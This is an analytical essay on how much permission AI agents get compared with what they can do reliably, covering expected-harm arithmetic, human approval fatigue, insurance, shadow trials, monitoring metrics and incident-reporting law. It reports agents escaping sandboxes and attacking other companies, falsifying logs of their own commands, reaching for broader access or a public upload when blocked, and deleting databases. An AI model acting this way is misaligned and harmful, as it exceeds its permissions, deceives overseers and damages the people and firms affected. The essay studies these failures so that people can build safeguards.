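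Much of the evidence from agents fits this account. Under automatic approval, users' output grew far less than the time Claude Code worked without interruption. In Anthropic's February sample of tool calls, no field other than software engineering accounted for more than a few percent. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay had argued that a human who must approve every action usually ends up "acting as a rubber stamp or is outcompeted by a less safe solution". Claude Code's users did rubber-stamp its approval prompts, but the software that replaced them as approvers was safer than they were in Anthropic's tests.

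Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the worry about competition. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its license. Unsafe companies may likewise lose the race to deploy agents, if customers and regulators can tell who caused the harm. The essay contrasts cars with social media, where identifying who caused harm is much harder and competition seems to have made products worse. Agents could resemble either case. The loss of a database is obvious, but Amazon and the *Financial Times* still disagreed about whether Kiro was to blame.

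A changed default is harder to reconcile with the theory of slow diffusion, which treats adoption as something people decide to do. Claude Code's users got automatic approval without doing anything. The slow step, adopting the product, was over before the permission changed. Small companies are another exception. A founder like Jason Lemkin can start using an agent without waiting for a procurement department or a safety committee, so organizational inertia protects such a founder much less than it protects ExxonMobil.

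The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the strongest evidence against relying on slow diffusion for protection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development, but these agents attacked other companies during their developers' own tests. Productivity gains may have to wait for organizations to change how they work, but Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break into its servers. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider an agent that escapes from an obscure deployer and copies itself, but they treat it as a misalignment problem, where slow adoption offers no defense.

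## Which side of the gap carries more risk

Premise 4 of the overhang argument is that safeguards and institutions adjust more slowly than permission, and premise 5 is that harm therefore arrives before protection. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits both premises, because OpenAI did not yet have monitoring that would have caught it. Claude Code fits neither, because Anthropic released its automatic check together with the extra permission. A simple model shows how much the order of permission and safeguards matters and estimates the risks on both sides of the gap in dollars.

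### A model of expected harm

The harm to expect from an agent in one month is:

Expected monthly harm = *n* × *h* × (1 − *k*) × *L*

Here *n* is the number of actions the agent attempts, *h* is the share of them that are harmful, *k* is the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches, and *L* is the average loss from each harmful action the reviewer misses. A release mainly raises *n*. Excess permission tends to raise *h* and *L*, because the agent takes on tasks it does badly, on systems it didn't need to touch.

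Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers gives two values for *k*. The testers missed 910 dangerous commands, and the automatic check missed 116 of the same commands. Replacing such reviewers with the check cuts harm per action by a factor of about 7.8. Total harm still rises if the number of actions or the average loss grows by a larger factor.

A hypothetical company's agent attempts 10,000 actions a month. One in 10,000 is harmful, and each harmful action that gets through costs the company $20,000.

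| Who reviews the actions | Actions a month | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | $17,280 |
| Automatic check | 10,000 | $2,200 |
| Automatic check | 100,000 | $22,000 |
| People | 100,000 | $172,800 |

If the company adopts the check and its agent then takes ten times as many actions, the company loses more each month than it did at the start, although each action is far safer. If the tenfold growth comes three months before the check, the company loses $518,400 in those three months, compared with $66,000 if the check is already in place. With the check in place, the number of actions would have to grow 78-fold to lose as much in three months. In this example, whether the check comes before or after the growth matters more than the size of the gap.

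The $518,400 is probably too low, because people who have to approve ten times as many actions get tired. The testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, the three months would cost $570,000. If the company turned approval off because there were too many prompts, the cost would be $600,000.

The difference was smaller in real Claude Code sessions. Among those Anthropic analyzed, serious harm was about 2.6 times as common with manual approval as with the automatic check, compared with 7.8 times in the tester study. Users of automatic approval also produced about 25% more pull requests. If their agents took 25% more actions, switching to automatic approval reduced total harm by 84% using the ratio from the tester study, or by 52% using the ratio from real sessions. Both estimates are rough because the sessions were not a random sample. For a careful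 person who used to catch 95% of dangerous commands, however, the switch would more than double the harm from each action.

### Whether protection comes late

Anthropic could release Claude Code's check and Fable 5's safeguards alongside the new permission because it controlled both. At Replit and Railway, the protections that would have prevented the deletions came after customers had lost data. But controlling both doesn't guarantee that a company will prevent harm, since OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face and was responsible for monitoring them.

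Institutions are slower to adapt. Insurers usually begin with limited coverage of a new risk and expand it as they collect data on losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this won't work for agents, because they improve so quickly that the loss data soon describe obsolete systems. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys used different standards, but the difference between the figures is still large.

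Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in conventional policies not designed for them, so insurers could owe money for losses they never priced. Rosanes also notes that the company behind the underlying report certifies and insures agents, so it would benefit if businesses decided their ordinary policies were not enough.

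Electricity had a similar delay. In 1894, twelve years after Edison opened his first central power station, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with electrical hazards. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for institutions. Premise 5 does not always follow from it, because a company that controls a release can hold it back until the protection is ready.

### What an average leaves out

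*L* is a single number in the model, but the loss depends on both what the agent can reach and what people can repair. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates the two, based on how banks estimate loan losses. An action's "blast radius" is the most it can damage. Recoverability is the chance that someone notices the damage multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it.

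Suppose an agent destroys records worth $20,000. If the company has a 90% chance of noticing and a 90% chance of restoring them if it notices, recoverability is 81% and the expected loss is $3,800. If the chance of noticing falls to 50%, the expected loss is $11,000, even though the backups are just as good.

The same paper gives the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps without review as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the chance that any one step is harmful. Under this formula, the chance grows slightly more slowly than the number of steps, although the paper describes it as growing faster. If *h* is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1.00% over 100 steps and 1.98% over 200. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that long unattended runs can be worse than this because one failure can lead to others before anybody detects it.

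That framework also assumes that a system's failure rate doesn't depend on how much of the work is automated, though it describes this assumption as possibly wrong. A system that makes more decisions will encounter more situations that its developers never tested, so raising *n* in the model above could also raise *h*. People also review a usually reliable system less carefully, so a lower *h* may lead to a lower *k*.

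Averages also obscure catastrophic losses. One loss of $20 million counts the same as a thousand losses of $20,000, though a company might survive the small losses and not the large one. Rare, large losses are also hard to learn about from experience. If one harmful action in a thousand cost $20 million and the rest averaged $20,000, the rare one would roughly double the average loss, but a company with one harmful action a month would see it only once every 83 years on average.

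The model also leaves out deliberate misuse. Approval prompts don't stop a criminal who wants the agent to break into a bank, because the criminal will approve every step. Restricting who can use an AI model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, addresses that danger more directly than restricting what the agent may do without approval.

### Harm from excess permission today

People who worry most about excess permission can point to real harm. PocketOS's customers had renters arrive without bookings because a token could delete more than its owner knew. An overhang does no damage of this kind while the capability stays unused.

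Trout and colleagues add that the worst incidents appear to be getting worse. They contrast invented refund policies in 2022 with wrongful death lawsuits in 2025. But cases like these mostly involve chatbots that gave people bad information or advice, so they are weak evidence about agents with too much access.

*AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it, and cites the Hugging Face attack. But slower adoption would not have prevented that attack, because it came from an internal test.

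Incident records also overrepresent the risks of excess permission, because people report a deleted database but not the work an agent could have done and didn't. Still, narrowing a token's permissions or separating a test database from a live one takes little effort and usually leaves the agent able to do its job, so these changes are worthwhile even if serious incidents are rare.

In Anthropic's February sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. The other 20%, roughly 200,000 calls, came from agents with no visible safeguard. Most of these calls were probably harmless, and some customers may have had safeguards that Anthropic couldn't see.

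### A release that reaches everyone at once

Others consider unused capability the greater danger because a release could affect many deployers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A bad update from any one of them could cause the same failure in thousands of businesses.

Suppose 10,000 companies each expect to lose $2,200 a month, or $22 million in total. If their agents fail independently, with losses of $20,000 each, the monthly total will usually be between about $20.7 million and $23.3 million. If all the harm instead comes from a shared flaw that strikes every company at once, on average once in 100 months, the average is still $22 million a month, but a month when it strikes costs $2.2 billion. An insurer with $25 million set aside could pay for a typical month of independent failures, but the shared failure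 would bankrupt it.

Insurers already cover disasters that hit many customers together, such as hurricanes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that a failure in a widely used model is harder to insure because a faulty update has no external cause and no measure, like a hurricane's wind speed, that helps predict the damage. The paper also mentions that a regulator could pull a model from the market. The US government's order in June had that effect on Fable 5. Every customer lost access at the same time, though this interrupted service rather than causing a wave of harmful actions.

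Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which an AI catastrophe causes about $100 billion in direct damage. The economy could then lose several trillion dollars of output if businesses slowed down and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage, as they did for terrorism after September 11. Rosanes points out that this is a scenario rather than a forecast.

Sharing one setting also has an advantage, because a fix reaches everyone at once, faster than any training course could improve every human reviewer. After tests by Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened its automatic check, and the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

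These two positions are closer than they look, because a sudden release does most of its damage by giving agents permission for jobs they do badly, which is excess permission on a large scale. They differ on whether to worry more about the many small cases happening now or a large one that has not happened yet. There is better evidence for the small cases, but the absence of a large one so far is weak evidence against an event that might occur once in a hundred months.

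### Unused capability as time to prepare

A gap can also give people time to prepare. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) makes this argument about the gap between the best AI models and those anyone can obtain. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Something that first needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner concludes that governments can't keep a dangerous capability from criminals indefinitely without increasingly intrusive controls.

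Defenders do get a warning, though, because the best models show what criminals will soon be able to do. Toner calls the time before criminals catch up an "adaptation buffer". Defenders could use it to secure power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Delaying a capability's spread or forecasting the capability earlier makes the buffer longer.

Two groups have since measured the buffer for hacking, using open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2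 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. Each run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap grew, but either way defenders have months rather than years.

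Incomplete preparation can also help attackers, because a published security fix can reveal a weakness before users have received the fix. In another October report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn public fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits during this period, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Toner was writing about access to models, but much of the argument also applies to permission. While a company still limits its agent, it can narrow the agent's credentials, test a new check and practice restoring its backups. Unlike Toner's defenders, it can also decide when to lift the limit. The extra time has little value if nobody uses it to prepare. Many of Anthropic's users just clicked yes during the months of approval prompts, while Anthropic used that time to build and test an automatic check.

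Toner acknowledges that a buffer could be too short, and excludes the risk of losing control of AI systems from the argument. That exclusion matters for agents because a buffer against misuse depends on knowing roughly when other people will get a capability, but an agent that breaks out of its sandbox can end the waiting period at any time.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) would keep part of the gap open permanently. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they describe five levels of autonomy, ranging from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to an agent that writes and runs new code, with the system rather than a human in control. They oppose building agents that can write and run code beyond limits set in advance, and prefer systems that leave people some control.

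They collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, listed the values at stake, and judged how each would change as autonomy increased. They expected both gains and losses in efficiency, and greater risks to safety, security and privacy. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. This is an ethical analysis, and they did not measure how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm.

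The main historical example cited for human control is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake. The example supports human control of rare decisions with irreversible consequences, but it supports approval prompts much less. The officers had independent evidence and one urgent question to answer, whereas a Claude Code user may have a line of code to read and another prompt coming a few seconds later.

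Mitchell and colleagues also argue that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, humans should keep some control over it, even if it is meant to help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. This is persuasive when control means being able to stop the system, since an off switch barely interferes with the system's work until someone uses it. Requiring approval for every action interferes far more and, in Anthropic's tests, caught few dangerous commands.

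Mitchell and colleagues' definition of a fully autonomous agent is hard to apply to coding agents, which write and run new code all day. Much depends on whether the limits around the agent hold. OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked the company where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote the paper. A rule against developing fully autonomous agents would need to cover containment too.

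### The cost of waiting

So far the model includes only harm, but a company also has to consider what each action is worth. In the invented example, the expected harm per action is $1.73 with human reviewers and 22 cents with the automatic check. If an action is worth $1, the company should wait for the check before expanding. If it is worth $5, the extra 90,000 actions a month bring in $450,000 and cause about $155,500 in additional harm without the check, so the company would lose more by waiting than by expanding now.

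The calculation is fair only if the company that gains also pays for the damage. Hugging Face suffered the break-in but gained nothing from OpenAI's test. Liability and insurance can make the company running the agent pay for more of the damage, which is one reason it matters that insurers are adjusting slowly.

In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed adoption because they were concerned about errors. Slowing down was good judgment if the agents were too unreliable for the work, but it could have meant a large loss if they were reliable enough. In another survey, over 90% of respondents wanted insurance designed for the risks of advanced AI, which suggests that some of the hesitation is about who would pay for a failure.

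Anthropic warned in February that rules requiring a human to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its later tester study supports the warning. In medicine, waiting could lead to missed diagnoses as well as lost revenue.

### Reversibility, checking and shared settings

*L* is lower when people can undo a mistake, and *k* can be higher when the work is easy to check. The more users share a setting, the more can go wrong at once, though the average loss per action stays the same.

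| Work | Can people undo a mistake? | Can they check it easily? | Who shares the setting? | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code in a secure sandbox | Yes | Usually, by running tests | One user or many | Unused capability |
| Repairing ExxonMobil's sensor data | Yes, if they notice it | Yes, against the true data | One company | Depends on the error rate |
| Choosing equipment for an oil well | Not once it is in the well | No | One company | Excess permission |
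| Changing a live customer database | Only with good backups | Sometimes | Usually one company | Excess permission |
| Sending messages under a vendor's default | Often not | Sometimes | Possibly millions of people | Excess permission |

As *Separating Capability from Permission* argues for the data agent, checkable results and reversible actions justify more freedom. They also make delay harder to defend, since a company can try the agent on a few jobs, check the results and undo the failures. Where neither condition holds, the case for human control is much stronger, and time to prepare is worth more than the work lost by waiting.

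For most deployers today, excess permission is the greater risk. It has already caused serious damage, and much of it serves no purpose. Unused capability mainly means that useful work goes undone, though in some fields, as might be true in medicine, the delay harms people directly. It becomes a serious danger when someone plans to make it available to many users before testing the safeguards on the work those users do.

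Anthropic's October decision to extend automatic approval to most Claude apps comes close to that situation, because the company's published safety data cover only coding. Developers can run tests and restore an earlier version, but someone using the apps for email can't unsend a message to the wrong customer.

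## How to monitor both sides of the gap

A company has to test an agent on the company's own work to find both capability it isn't using and permission the agent can't handle, because Anthropic's tests on code can't show how often the agent will send a customer the wrong email. Most of the measures are easy to collect, but each can mislead.

### Measuring unused capability

The most direct way to check for a gap is to compare how reliably the agent does each job with how much permission it has for that job. The deployer can measure any overhang by the hours people spend each month approving or doing jobs the agent could handle alone. Counting hours rather than jobs keeps a hundred trivial jobs from outweighing one important one.

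Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a version that takes human review into account. The deployer sets a reliability target for the agent and its reviewers together, compares rules for when a human must check the work, picks the one that meets the target with the least human review, and tests it on new cases. They tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, which asked, for example, whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy with human help required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 10,000 audits, using Sonnet 5 would save 960 reviews, despite its slightly lower score.

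This method requires cases with known right answers, which some work lacks. ExxonMobil, for example, has none for its agent that advises on wells.

The share of sessions that run without human approval is easier to collect. If it is low for work the agent does reliably, people are probably leaving capability unused. But the share counts a session that fixes a typo the same as one that rebuilds a database. It also leaves out sessions where people approve everything without reading it, so it can overstate how closely people supervise the agent.

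Vendors can also track the exceptions that users make to approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by five percentage points every five weeks. If that continued, the time to reach 75% would be:

(75 − 49.5) ÷ 5 × 5 weeks = 25.5 weeks

That is about 26 weeks, or some time in December. But the same straight line passes 100% after about a year, so growth has to slow. An S-shaped curve with the same starting point and initial speed reaches 75% in 28 weeks if everyone eventually writes a rule, and in 42 weeks if a fifth of users never do. An influx of beginners could also lower the share, even if no existing user changed anything.

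Anthropic's switch to automatic approval in August made the forecast obsolete. The switch removed most of the prompts that had led people to write rules, and it also set aside the broadest rules, so the share no longer measures how freely the agent can act.

Deployers should therefore watch for announced changes to vendor defaults, which are the clearest warning of a sudden release. Someone has to read the release notes promptly, because the notice may be as short as a week, as it was for Claude Code's subscribers. Administrators can lock a default across their organization so that a vendor's change doesn't take effect until they have reviewed it. But an announcement doesn't show whether the agent is ready for the extra permission, and a new model can change what an agent does even if no setting changes.

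### Shadow trials

A shadow trial lets a deployer test an agent on real work before giving it permission to act. The agent handles the same cases as the people who normally do the job, but its actions don't take effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) specifies that the trial should block anything irreversible and any change to an outside system. The deployer then compares what the agent proposed with what those people decided.

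Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 customer emails while its staff answer them as usual. The staff don't see the agent's drafts, because they might copy them, which would raise agreement without improving the agent. The agent and the staff choose the same response in 940 cases. A senior employee reviews the other 60 without knowing who wrote which answer, and decides that the agent was wrong in 35 and the staff in 25. If both were right whenever they agreed, the agent's success rate is 96.5% and the staff's is 97.5%. The company should also check a sample of the 940, since both could have made the same mistake.

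*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to using agents in small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan. A shadow-mode trial can expose the agent's errors, missing data, and corrections that employees make without recording them. An agent that replaced those employees would not make those corrections.

Shadow trials work less well for long tasks. Once the agent proposes something different from what the person did, the rest of the case follows the person's choice, so the trial doesn't show how the agent would have handled the consequences of its own. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that its actions have no effect. After a successful trial, the company could let the agent answer 5% of the emails for real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar limited release for AI controllers in safety-critical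 systems, with full deployment only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the ability to undo changes.

### Measuring excess permission

For excess permission, the most important measure is how often the agent does harm that nobody asked for, broken down by severity. Anthropic's two scales, one for severity and one for how explicitly the user requested the action, are a reasonable model. The measured rate depends heavily on how well the company detects harm. It will be zero if the company doesn't look for harm, and it will rise when monitoring improves even if the agents behave as before.

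Near misses are more common than harm, so they provide earlier warning. Anthropic described one in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped both actions. A rising count of near misses can mean that the agent is getting worse or that the check is getting better, and the count leaves out everything the check missed. The deployer should also record what the agent does after an action is blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when someone refuses a request.

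An approval rate close to 100% is a reason to check whether reviewers are paying attention. The deployer can do this by occasionally planting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and counting how many reviewers stop it. This estimates the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, one of the terms in the expected-harm model. The estimate will be too high if the fakes are easier to spot than real mistakes.

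Time spent per review can be even more misleading. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between the submission of the code and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code was probably just waiting longer in a queue, since reviewers' comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. A manager who saw only the times might have thought that reviewers were becoming more careful.

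The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

Very short review times are more informative, since nobody can read a complicated command in a second. But even a careful reviewer may lack the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves all the code inside the script.

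A daily count of irreversible actions, listed by kind, is more useful than their share of all actions. The share shows how often the agent has only one chance to get something right, but it falls when the agent takes extra reversible steps, even if the number of irreversible actions stays the same.

A deployer can look for excess permission before anything goes wrong by reviewing which access the agent never uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Such a review might have shown PocketOS that the token it used for web domains could also delete storage. But the deployer shouldn't remove all unused access, because an emergency account may go unused for years.

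The opposite mistake is to assume that the agent needs all the access it uses. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 models and found that most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would have been enough. They did so more often after a tool had failed. In a log of used access, these choices would look like evidence that the agent needed the more powerful tool.

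Finally, the deployer should regularly test a backup by restoring it, and record how long this takes and how much recent data is missing. The test should also confirm that the agent's credentials can't delete the backup. Restoring a database doesn't undo a password leak or a mistaken email, so a successful test is no reason to relax the limits on the agent's access to passwords and email.

### How many clean tasks are enough?

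A deployer can calculate how much a clean record proves. If an agent does harm in a share *r* of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without doing harm is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r* when *r* is small, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. It takes about 3,000 clean tasks to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

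Ten clean approvals, by comparison, are very weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that an agent with that record could still have a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Both work for a company that sells software for deciding when to give agents more permission, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

A developer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day needs 150 working days, or about seven months, to reach 3,000 tasks. A new model restarts the count, because the record covers only the old model's work. Wider access restarts it too, because the agent has not yet had a chance to make the mistakes that the new access allows. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, so a developer who switched to each model on release would have had to start again before reaching 3,000. A hundred such developers could reach 3,000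 in two days by pooling their records, as long as they did similar work.

But the tasks are rarely independent. Five hundred tasks from the same well-organized project are weaker evidence about other projects than 500 varied tasks. Human reviewers make the agent's record look cleaner when they stop its mistakes. Taneja and Weber warn that such a record is partly evidence about the reviewer. The deployer should count every harmful action a reviewer blocked as a failure by the agent.

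A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true rate of harmful actions is 1 in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the allowed rate, it still has a 26% chance of doing harm at least once in 3,000 tasks. With only one harmful action, the deployer needs about 4,700 tasks in total to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

Even that rate may be too high. At exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one harmful action in the next 3,000 tasks. The deployer should set the target according to how many failures it could tolerate and how bad they might be. For some actions, no number of clean tasks is enough. Taneja and Weber never let an agent perform 13 of their 33 kinds of action unattended, however good its record, because a good record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible. These 13 include using credentials and deleting data. They also include every software deployment, which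 seems too strict for a small fix that engineers can undo in seconds.

### A sample policy

Here is a policy for a company whose agent answers customers' emails. The thresholds are invented, but the 0-to-10 severity scale is Anthropic's.

| What happens | What the company does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staff spend over 20 hours a month approving one kind of email | Starts a shadow trial for that kind | Support manager |
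| The agent completes 3,000 clean tasks of that kind with the current model | Lets it send that kind without approval for six months | Head of risk, at the support manager's request |
| The automatic check blocks the same kind of mistake twice in a week | Requires approval again for that kind of email | Any support employee, at once |
| The agent does unrequested harm of severity 4 to 6 | Requires approval again for all emails | Any support employee, at once |
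| The agent does harm of severity 7 or more, or tries to get around a block | Stops the agent and revokes its credentials | Any employee, at once |
| Reviewers miss over half of the planted requests | Narrows the agent's access and sends reviewers fewer prompts | Head of risk |
| The vendor releases a new model, or the agent needs wider access | Restarts the count | Nobody, because the rule is automatic |
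| The agent doesn't use some of its access for 90 days | Removes it, except for emergency access | IT administrator |

Under this policy, the agent always needs approval to delete customer records or issue a refund of more than $500. The company can keep the old model running with its existing permission while the new one does a shadow trial on the same emails, so an upgrade doesn't bring back months of approval prompts.

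Tightening the agent's permission is easier than loosening it, as *AI-GRACE* recommends. Someone who sees the agent doing harm shouldn't have to wait for a meeting to restrict it. Widening its permission takes a decision by a named person who isn't under pressure to answer emails faster. The six-month limit protects against what *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) calls authority creep. The paper reports that staff in financial services have relaxed agents' confirmation requirements a little at a time, and quotes one account that "no one made the decision at all". The result was a system with the authority of a high-risk deployment that was still under the rules for a cautious pilot.

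A small shop may never complete 3,000 similar tasks with one model, so it should rely more on narrow access and tested backups, which limit the damage whatever the agent's error rate is.

### Who can see what agents do

Anthropic can't reliably group calls to its public API into sessions, and each deployer sees only its own sessions, so both can easily miss rare failures. Customers could label the calls that belong together, but the labels would reveal more about their business. Anthropic has called for research across the industry on methods that protect privacy. If someone runs an open-source agent with an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can see what the agent does.

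Deployers also need logs that the agent can't alter. Some agents at OpenAI falsified records of their own commands, so the most trustworthy record comes from the system the agent acted on, such as the database or the mail server. An outside review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and the company has since expanded that monitoring.

Regulators see the least, because they mostly depend on companies to report incidents, and those reports can arrive late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, it took a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google disclosed this almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about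 it.

### What companies have to report

No single U.S. federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. In October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force then put a defense official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Federal agencies have also published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents.

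State laws are stricter but cover very few incidents:

| Place | In force | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California | Now | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union | Now | Without undue delay |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. But its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers events such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, or a catastrophic risk that becomes reality, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion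 in property damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state's public-records law won't apply to incident reports, so other deployers may not learn from them.

California officials said even the attack on Hugging Face fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no agent's escape had yet clearly met the states' definition.

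In the EU, the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers and analysts disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover it, because nobody was hurt and the attack did no serious damage to property or critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

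GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training and internal testing. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and some legal protection for companies that report early. These changes would produce more reports of cases like the attack on Hugging Face. They would do less to reveal ordinary excess permission, because a company like PocketOS isn't a frontier developer and doesn't have to tell anyone when its agent deletes a database. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting that also covers open models and widely used agents.

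### Whether to require approval for every action

In February, Anthropic advised against regulations that would require every deployer to have a human approve each agent action, citing how experienced users supervise Claude Code. It argued that rules should instead focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

There are reasonable arguments for requiring approval. An inspector can easily check whether a company has an approval step, but would find it much harder to establish that someone was in a position to intervene. Intervention can also come too late. Nobody watching PocketOS's agent could have stopped the single request that deleted the database. Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from software, which it acknowledges is unusually easy to supervise because people can run the code to see whether it works. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work may take as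 much expertise as doing it. Mitchell and her colleagues, who oppose fully autonomous agents, would add that people should keep some control even over systems that perform well.

These objections justify requiring approval for irreversible actions, but requiring it for every action would bring back approval fatigue. A regulator could require approval for a short list of actions, such as deleting customer records or making large payments, and ask each company to show how many planted mistakes its reviewers caught.
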